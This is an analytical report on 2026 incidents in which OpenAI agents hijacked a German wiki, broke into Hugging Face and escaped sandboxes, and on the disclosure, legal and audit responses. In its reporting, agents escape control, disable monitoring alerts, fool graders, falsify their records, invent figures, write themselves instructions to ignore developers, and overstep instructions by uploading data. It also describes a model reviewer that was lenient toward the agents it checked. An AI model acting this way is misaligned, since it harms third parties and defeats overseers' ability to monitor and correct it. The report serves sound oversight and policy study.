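The DseWiki episode was a little worse than ordinary spam. The site's operator spent hours cleaning up, and agents tried to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that this amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed that.

### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, the day before the agents stopped. The researchers conclude that the company had discovered the message board and probably intervened. That is a reasonable inference, but the tasks could have ended that day for another reason.

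Thirty-three OpenAI-linked addresses visited one improvised message board on 26 June, so people at OpenAI were apparently studying it by then. The next day, on-call staff advised that another such board, in the package service, was no reason to stop a hacking test. This fits the pattern of poor communication inside the company that summer. It looks more likely that people at OpenAI failed to pass on what they knew than that nobody there knew it.

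Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials had known about the hijacking for weeks. Two people familiar with the matter said the officials kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said some investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but others at the company, including legal advisers, resisted.

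The word "weeks" doesn't fit easily with 21 June, which was almost eleven weeks earlier. Different people may have learned of the wiki at different times. A research team could have seen it in June and treated it as a curiosity, while more senior staff heard about it in July or August, when its importance was much easier to see. Reuters doesn't name the officials, so its report doesn't establish that Sam Altman or anyone else at the very top knew.

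OpenAI replied that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". This denial is quite narrow, as Willison says, because it doesn't address resistance from anyone outside the legal team or the decision to keep quiet. The company also said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident.

The researchers also think that a different group of agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI can fairly defend leaving the wiki out of its technical report of 26 August. Its answers to Congress are harder to defend. On 10 August, Representative Casar's office asked how many times OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised internet access from training or evaluation environments, and it later complained that OpenAI hadn't answered. A footnote in OpenAI's response mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities",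 which could mean the wiki, the escape through the package service in late May, or both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, calls the response a cover-up. At the least, the footnote was too vague to inform a lawmaker about thousands of posts on somebody else's website.

On 5 September OpenAI explained more fully that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and reported it in publications such as system cards. It said it had seen the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already described, but had followed its usual security incident response for the Hugging Face break-in because that had compromised two companies' security. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* quotes the company's admission that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

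This is plausible for June, when a team studying misbehaviour might not have thought of the wiki's operator as a victim. It is less convincing for late August, after Hugging Face had shown what agents with a message board could do. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki. If the Commission received it before 4 September, OpenAI was keeping the episode from the public while already regarding it as more than research.

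Willison doubts that a cover-up makes sense, since the evidence was already on the public internet, but the site was so obscure that no outside researcher noticed for two months. If getting caught would harm a company three times as much as owning up, hiding is in its interest when the chance of discovery is below one in three. OpenAI may well have thought the chance was lower than that.

Discovery certainly hurt OpenAI. Within days, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to Altman complaining that the agents' campaign was "more sprawling and significant" than OpenAI had disclosed. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers, doubted that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. That is possible, but public disclosure in late June would have had to change OpenAI's hacking tests within about two weeks to prevent the attack. The tests might have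 changed sooner if the researchers who had seen the wiki had messaged the staff who ran them.

### OpenAI's new disclosure procedure

OpenAI published its promised framework on 16 September. According to Fried and Sabin, any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and safety and alignment teams then review it and put it on one of three tracks:

- OpenAI publishes a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
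- It publishes one that needs a minor investigation within twelve business days.
- A larger investigation takes longer, and generally involves a complex case affecting third parties.

OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it has finished investigating, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. An employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI says the framework favours transparency even when the company isn't sure an incident matters. It also says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

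If the clock had started on Monday 22 June, a target of twelve business days for the wiki case would have fallen around 8 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. But the wiki belonged to a third party, so OpenAI could have put the case on the slow track. The deadlines are loosest for the cases most likely to have affected outsiders.

The right of appeal is useful if a middle manager is the obstacle, but much less so if executives or lawyers are, as Reuters' sources said they were in the summer investigation. Employees must also feel safe using it, and the three dismissed safety researchers would doubt that it is safe.

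In Dye's terms, a public procedure makes silence a little more informative, because outsiders now know that staff are supposed to look for incidents and report them. OpenAI could make silence much more informative by publishing quarterly counts of how many cases employees flagged, how many went on each track and how often someone overruled a request to disclose. If a quarter passed with no reports, zero flagged cases would suggest that nobody was looking, while 200 would raise the question of why none were disclosed.

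### The six incidents

OpenAI released six reports along with the framework:

- An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions to itself into summaries of its own work, including instructions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes, made up missing historical data and hid mismatches between versions of a source.
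- A model that couldn't find some company earnings searched the web for other people's exposed login keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and finally invented the figures.
- Models uploaded data and an image from a task to public file-hosting sites, once in October 2025 and once in January, without asking the user.
- Agents in separate training samples used the package service to exchange requests and answers.
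- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public sites so that others could fetch it, despite instructions to use only local files.

None of these incidents was nearly as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. We would expect a list like this from a company that hid its worst cases, but also from an honest company whose other incidents were mostly minor. The report on the package service also added little new information, since OpenAI had discussed similar behaviour at the Black Hat conference in August.

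The report on the Astra model is better evidence of candour. OpenAI had released Astra less than two weeks earlier, so it had a strong commercial reason not to disclose that a related model was generating instructions to itself to ignore its developers.

OpenAI describes the six as behaviour it had observed "in the last six months", yet one of the uploads happened in October, eleven months before publication. The company may have found it only when reviewing old records. If so, the new targets of six and twelve days wouldn't have helped much, because those periods can't begin until somebody notices the behaviour.

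A week later, outsiders again reported agent activity before OpenAI did. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) traced agent activity back to at least 6 March, two months before the earliest previously reported episodes. They found three attempts to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website that agents targeted on 20 and 21 June, and linked at least some of the activity to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. OpenAI may not have known about these attempts, or may have been investigating them on its slow track. Outsiders can't tell which from the public record, a problem the framework was supposed to reduce.

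### Tens of thousands of episodes

Ten days after these six reports, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Mills' sources said the number could grow well beyond that.

The figure covers very different events. Some happened in the real world and others in internal tests, and the models did not always succeed in getting past a safeguard. In some tests, staff were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, so an episode there may mean only that the test worked. The episodes listed by the sources range from hijacking websites to "self-prompting", in which a model writes instructions to itself. Most of the episodes so far are not known to have harmed anyone.

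Large totals are also easy to reach when companies run so many tests. A company that doubled its testing could double its total without its models becoming any more dangerous.

The count depends just as much on the unit. The wiki could count as one incident, 3,700 named accounts or 18,000 posts. The break-in at Hugging Face could count as one incident or about 700 agents. Mills' sources didn't explain how they were counting, so their figures can't be sensibly compared with OpenAI's six reports.

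A hypothetical breakdown shows how much the total could obscure. Suppose there were 30,000 episodes and staff had provoked 90% of them, leaving 3,000. If the model failed in half of those, or 1,500, and 2% of the failures affected somebody outside the company, the public would have 30 cases to worry about. That is 0.1% of the headline figure but five times as many as OpenAI published on 16 September. California's figure of more than 80 might be a similar subset, though neither the state nor OpenAI has said so.

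When asked about scale, OpenAI has mostly compared other incidents with its worst one. It told Reuters on 9 September that it had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That could be true whether OpenAI had found five lesser break-ins or five hundred. Altman conceded later that month that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". The public would learn far more from a table with one row for each level of severity, and separate columns for provoked tests, ordinary tests and incidents that reached outsiders, than from either the total or the comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic will have to sort their episodes in roughly this way to decide which ones to investigate first.

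## What the law requires developers to report

Developers probably did not have to report most of their 2026 incidents. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers to report critical safety incidents, but three of the four kinds of incident the laws define involve death, injury or enormous damage. The fourth involves a model deceiving its developer, and it is doubtful whether even the Hugging Face break-in qualifies. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice have somewhat broader reporting duties.

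### Who must report, and to whom

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It was the only one of the three state laws that applied in July 2026, because New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois developers have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and begin audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no later date for incident reports.

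| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same as California | Developers that sign the code |
| What counts | Four categories | The same four | The same four | Includes serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
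| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 5 days for a breach, 15 for serious harm |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and national authorities |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

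The New York details come mostly from two law firms' summaries, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) is the source for the New York fine. The Next Web describes the EU deadlines, which start when a developer becomes aware of the incident. The EU code is voluntary, but the EU fine comes from the AI Act. The European Commission couldn't impose that fine on model developers until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

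California and Illinois give developers only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In both states, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report.

The starting point of a deadline can matter as much as its length. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company could argue that it hasn't discovered one until its lawyers agree on what happened. Illinois's runs from when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the Hugging Face break-in counted as such an incident, and both deadlines ran from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it under California's rule and 23 July under Illinois's.

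The reports can be very short. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer doesn't have to say how it detected the incident, how strong its sandbox was, or whether it had seen warning signs.

California and Illinois also exempt these reports from public-records requests. California must instead publish an anonymised summary each year, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first due date as 1 January 2027. If that summary shows no reports, it would suggest that no developer thought anything it did in 2026 was reportable. Illinois's first summary isn't due until 2029.

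### The Hugging Face break-in under the four categories

All three states define a critical safety incident as any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.
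- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied these categories to the break-in within days of OpenAI's announcement. It injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, which ruled out the first three categories. OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents, but loss of control isn't enough without an injury.

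Arnold and Llerena found the deception category harder to apply. The agents had tried to pass a test with stolen information, which might be deception or might just be using every available means to solve the task. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking on a specific task rather than deception or an attack on a real company. They thought the catastrophic risk condition was the hardest to meet, since the incident was far from causing mass casualties.

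The findings published in August make deception easier to establish. Agents had tried to fool the automatic grader, and a few had falsified parts of their own records. OpenAI said the records its graders and monitors saw were unaffected.

OpenAI's statement doesn't settle the question of deception. The law covers a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which most naturally describes the aim rather than the result. On that reading, a failed attempt would still count.

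OpenAI has better arguments. A grader scores a test, so calling it a control or a form of monitoring is a stretch. The company wasn't running its reasoning monitors on these tests, so the agents had no such monitor to deceive. They also got out of the sandbox by exploiting software flaws, which is closer to breaking in than to deceiving anyone. The falsified records fit the law's wording better, because a developer relies on its records to find out what its models did.

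The statement that the records were unaffected helps OpenAI more with the condition about catastrophic risk. That condition concerns the manner of the deception, and a few failed attempts to falsify records don't demonstrate much danger. The attack as a whole demonstrates more. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if the potential harm is large enough. A court might find the condition met if it considered the whole attack, but probably not if it considered only the attempts to falsify records.

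So the August findings strengthen the case for a duty to report, but the case is still not strong. A company must report only if every condition holds, so it can easily conclude that it needn't. For example, if there were a 75% chance that the agents' conduct counted as deception, an 80% chance that the exception didn't apply and a 60% chance that the risk condition held, the chance of all three would be 36%, assuming they were independent.

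Timing is also a problem, because the evidence of falsified records came out more than three weeks after 4 August. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may have to investigate an incident to learn whether it is reportable, when the purpose of a report is to bring out such information. They would instead require a report if an event was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous area or exposed a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face break-in meets all three tests, and a company could have known that on the first day.

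Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks leaving out the OpenAI hack was a mistake. OpenAI may have filed a report anyway, but the public wouldn't know because of the secrecy rule.

### The German wiki and the disabled monitors

The German wiki case is further from the legal definition. Agents impersonated the wiki's moderators, but this deceived the site rather than OpenAI. They also shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions, which comes closer to the definition, although an agent can get around a restriction without deceiving anyone. The exception for tests wouldn't help OpenAI, because the agents were doing research tasks. But it would be very hard to argue that posting answers on an old programming wiki demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe.

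The EU code doesn't clearly cover the wiki either. The Next Web concludes that the case counts as neither a serious cybersecurity breach nor serious harm, and agrees with OpenAI that there was no clear standard for reporting it. OpenAI still sent the Commission a report about the wiki, so companies can report more than the law clearly requires.

A less famous episode may come closest to the deception category. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Disabling a monitor plainly subverts it, and the exception for tests doesn't apply if this happened during ordinary internal work. Whether OpenAI had to report it would depend on how the agents did it and how much danger it demonstrated. An agent that hid its activity from the monitor would be a much clearer case than one that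 switched the monitor off by mistake while fixing something else.

### Why the law excuses some tests

The exception exists because developers often try to make their models deceive them during tests. For example, Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise revealed a lot of harmful behaviour without hurting anyone. If every such result required a report, a company that ran 10,000 tests for deception could have to file thousands of reports with the state, and regulators would struggle to find the serious cases. Developers would also have a reason to stop testing, since a company that ran no tests would have nothing to report.

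SB 53 has no general exclusion for internal tests, and its reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use. The law makes an exception only in the deception category, and only for a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED describes a broader exclusion than the text contains when it says the law excludes the kind of internal evaluation OpenAI was running.

Whether a hacking test qualifies for the exception depends on what "this" means. If it means deceiving the developer, a hacking test doesn't qualify, but if it means aggressive behaviour in general, almost any hacking test does. A developer could also add just one sentence to the plan for every dangerous test, saying that the developer is also looking for deception, and the exception might then cover the whole test.

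Even the narrow reading of the exception leaves a gap. Suppose a developer tests whether a model will lie to its monitor, and the model lies, uses the opportunity to escape and breaks into a real company. Because the developer designed the test to elicit the lie, it could claim the exception even though containment had failed. Legislators could close this gap by ending the exception as soon as a model's actions reach a system or person outside the test. Developers could still provoke deception in a sealed environment without reporting it, which is the activity that deserves protection.

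### The reward for not assessing

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries could reveal dangers before an incident, but a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise.

Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, companies have an incentive to skip it or make it less rigorous. For example, if an assessment costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a problem that would delay work at a cost of $20 million, skipping it would save the company $5 million on average, before counting any harm the problem might cause.

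The law limits this temptation by requiring a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches assessing risks from internal use. The developer can be fined for not following the framework, but it writes the framework itself. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess" catastrophic risks.

OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that SB 53 requires. The framework's risk assessments cover models the company has released, but cover models it uses internally only "in some cases". The promise to halt development of a "Critical" model is in the separate Preparedness Framework, so breaking that promise probably wouldn't violate SB 53's duty to follow the published framework. A developer can so limit its legal exposure by keeping its most demanding promises out of the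 document the law requires.

The law has more force when a framework does promise an assessment. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. OpenAI's framework describes estimating that risk, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of such assessments when they release a new model. OpenAI therefore owed the public a summary if it assessed Astra for loss of control, and may have broken its own framework if it didn't.

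The state can also learn of a problem from employees. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for dealing with critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or outside testers such as METR.

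### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The front page of the Attorney General's complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Neither law requires the state to show that 50 people died or that a model deceived its developer.

The unfair competition claim relies heavily on OpenAI's public statements. According to the complaint, OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself. As in the critics' factory argument, California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that anyone with an internet-connected computer shouldn't have to pay for protection from OpenAI's experiments.

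The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The total penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. Each of those defendants would owe $200,000 for 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion for a million misled customers. Boone adds that California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue. An order to change how it tests models could affect OpenAI more than a small penalty would.

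OpenAI answered that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created its disclosure framework.

OpenAI's other defence, that every major lab has identified the same challenge, may carry less weight in court than in public debate, because a court can find a common practice unreasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios, although most of the industry hadn't adopted them. That was a negligence case and doesn't decide California's claims.

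### Whether lawsuits improve containment or discourage disclosure

A company's chance of hiding an escape also affects how much it will spend to prevent one. A company with a 10% chance each year of an escape that would cost it $100 million in court can expect to lose $10 million a year if it always discloses. If it hides every escape and outsiders discover half of them, it can expect to lose $5 million a year.

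Now suppose that the company could halve the chance of an escape by spending $4 million a year on containment. This would save it $5 million if it is open but only $2.5 million if it is secretive, because secrecy reduces its expected losses from an escape. The spending therefore pays for itself only if the company is open.

A duty to report could correct this if the penalty for silence were large enough. The company in the example saves an average of $50 million by hiding an escape, so a $1 million fine would make almost no difference. To remove that advantage, the penalty for concealment would have to add $100 million to what the company pays if caught.

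Boone notes that California also uses OpenAI's published research against the company, including a report that more capable models are harder to supervise. This gives other companies a reason to publish less. Arnold and Llerena had predicted in July that companies volunteering information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The unfair competition claim also gives companies a reason to make fewer safety promises, because a court would then have fewer statements it could call misleading.

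But legal pressure also brought out information that OpenAI hadn't volunteered. The public learned of the 80 losses of control through California's investigation. The legal threat didn't stop voluntary disclosure either. OpenAI published its six incident reports in September, after the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August. If California's case reaches the stage where each side must hand over evidence, the state could also seek the on-call notes and emails that would help explain OpenAI's decisions.

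Companies will probably work harder to prevent escapes that a victim would notice, while their lawyers become more cautious about publishing other escapes. OpenAI's main containment measures came months before the suit, so the suit can't explain them, though the prospect of one might have contributed.

Compulsory reporting would put candid developers at less of a disadvantage, because their competitors would have to report too. That may be one reason OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that governments can learn from problems without punishing whoever found them.

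American aviation regulators offer a stronger version of this bargain. They generally waive penalties for pilots who report their own violations within ten days, provided the violations were accidental. A similar rule for AI developers could waive the state's fine if a company promptly reported an escape, while still letting victims sue for their losses. The waiver would have to exclude companies that continued after a warning, and regulators would need access to internal records to identify them.

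## Outside investigations and the audits that would test the claim

Only a company's internal records can show whether it kept testing after a warning, and outsiders rarely see them. Greenblatt and two METR researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, took the most detailed outside look at the Hugging Face break-in. In six days at OpenAI, they learned a great deal about what its agents had done, but not why its staff had kept the tests going.

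### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI planned a two-day visit at the end of July 2026, then invited the three back twice in August after they raised questions about the data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems or query the internal-only model that ran about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to that model either.

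The extra visits changed the findings. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 from a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. Jackson and Ford quote Greenblatt's statement that the team's understanding of events "shifted greatly" once it had the fuller data. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying that data, but if it had stopped after two days, even honest investigators would have given the public a rather misleading account.

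They also checked how complete the final set was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in six days. Even working ten-hour days, they would have had about eight minutes for each, and many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. A person would need more than a working week to read one million tokens.

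The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol was an awkward choice because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. Its analysis often favored the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of Sol review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have been too harsh. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in Sol's work, but they weren't confident that they would have caught any.

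A model from another company might not have shared Sol's blind spots, though OpenAI would probably have objected to a competitor's model reading its agents' reasoning. Future investigators could avoid that problem by running a freely downloadable model on the developer's own computers.

### What the inquiry left out

OpenAI set the dates of the inquiry, from the agents' first takeover of the package service on 26 June to their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. These dates make sense for a history of the attack, but they exclude the sighting in late May and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. In practice, nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

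The inquiry didn't cover why on-call staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, although the alert fell within its official dates. The seven agreed questions were all about the models, their behaviour and the test. According to Greenblatt's summary of the inquiry, the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators also didn't check OpenAI's technical report, which they saw only when it was made public.

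This narrow focus came partly from METR. It had recently published a proposal for investigating a model's tendencies after an incident, and six of the seven questions closely resembled ones in that proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out some of METR's other topics, such as how the behaviour arose in training, but those were also about models. An accident investigator may be better than an AI researcher at examining staff decisions.

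### Investigators who need another invitation

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. This conflict of interest is minor because the credits went towards the inquiry itself.

OpenAI's control over the text was more important. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. It allowed them to publish only 30 quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than 100. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. They state that the published report notes anything else OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions.

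The investigators admit in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they were aware they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for being forthcoming.

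This admission helps readers decide which parts of the report to trust most. The pressure was to be kind, so the findings that embarrass OpenAI are probably sound, and the praise, including the description of the exercise as "an excellent precedent", deserves a little less weight. Cotra doesn't want the arrangement to become permanent. According to Jackson and Ford, she wrote afterwards that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily.

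### What outside testers usually see

Most outside scrutiny of AI companies happens before a release, when a developer lets an organisation such as METR, Apollo Research or AISI test a new model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

- With "black-box" access, testers can send the model requests and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning.
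- With "grey-box" access, they can also see some of its internal calculations or train it further on their own data.
- With "white-box" access, they can examine and alter its internal workings in full.

Testers usually get the first, and they get little time. The EU code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time they can find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed.

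Outside investigators often have to take the company's word for what they can't examine themselves. In one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. METR would have learned much more from seeing those results.

Charnock and colleagues recognise that longer testing takes up developers' staff time and can delay a release, so the pressures that may weaken containment may also shorten outside tests. Longer testing also poses a technical difficulty, because a model can change so much in 20 business days that the testers end up examining the wrong version.

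More access of this kind would improve capability tests but do little to settle the dispute about incentives. A tester with complete access to GPT-5.6 Sol could learn what the model can do, but not why someone at OpenAI restarted a test.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors examine the whole company, including its governance records and how it allocates computing power, and interview its staff. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend that leading companies adopt soon, would rely less on what the company says about itself. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth aren't yet feasible. Several of the authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems and could gain from more auditing. The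 levels are still useful whoever does the audit, because the phrase "independently audited" doesn't specify how much assurance an audit provides.

### The Illinois audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that neither California nor New York has such a rule.

The Illinois General Assembly gave these auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. They must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls in detail. That assessment must cover whether the senior people responsible have real authority, which was one of the uncertainties at OpenAI in June and July. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

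But the audit covers only one section of the law, which is mainly about the developer's safety framework. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to compare the developer's internal list of incidents with what it told the state. The developer also writes the framework, and if the framework doesn't promise to stop a test after a serious alert, an auditor can't fault the developer for continuing. The framework must at least describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents and manages the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use, so a careful auditor could check the developer's conduct against those descriptions.

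The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may legally have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's results. But the law doesn't limit how many years in a row a developer can hire the same auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this conflict of interest matters in pollution auditing. Their paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire a private firm to measure their pollution each year and send the results to the regulator.

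The old system had rules to keep auditors honest. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for false reports. But plants chose their own auditors and typically paid them about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

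The researchers took 473 plants in and around two cities and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor's fee came from a common fund and was high enough to cover the work, at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
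- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more.

Independent engineers also rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system.

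Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the dishonesty came largely from the arrangement rather than from a few bad firms. People in the same job behaved quite differently when their incentives changed, which makes the critics' argument about AI companies more plausible but doesn't show that incentives had this effect at OpenAI.

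The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator penalised plants. It issued a closure warning or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant was more than ten times over the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the plant was less than one and a half times over. Honest audits changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

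3ie, which helped fund the trial, reported that Gujarat's regulator was changing its rules in response to the findings.

### What carries over to AI

Illinois's system resembles Gujarat's old one in the most important respect, because the company chooses its auditor and can decide whether to rehire it. Gujarat's experience suggests that independence rules alone won't be enough. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, so it could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund without creating a new way to raise money.

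METR takes no fees, but it needs access from developers, and a developer can withhold that as easily as a plant in Gujarat could hire another auditor. A legal right of access would solve this problem where a common fund wouldn't, provided that an outside body also chose the investigator.

The trial can't show which of its four changes produced the results. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began, but they didn't test the bonus separately. They also argue that the changes reinforce each other. If Illinois adopted the common fund without the rechecks, an auditor could accept the fee and still do a superficial job.

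Audits are harder to recheck at an AI company. In Gujarat, engineers could return to the same chimney within a couple of weeks and measure the same pollutant. Nobody can repeat a decision that on-call staff made in June, and a second auditor who rereads the records may reasonably disagree with the first about what those staff should have understood. The Gujarat auditors also had numerical limits to check against, whereas an auditor could honestly approve almost anything under OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

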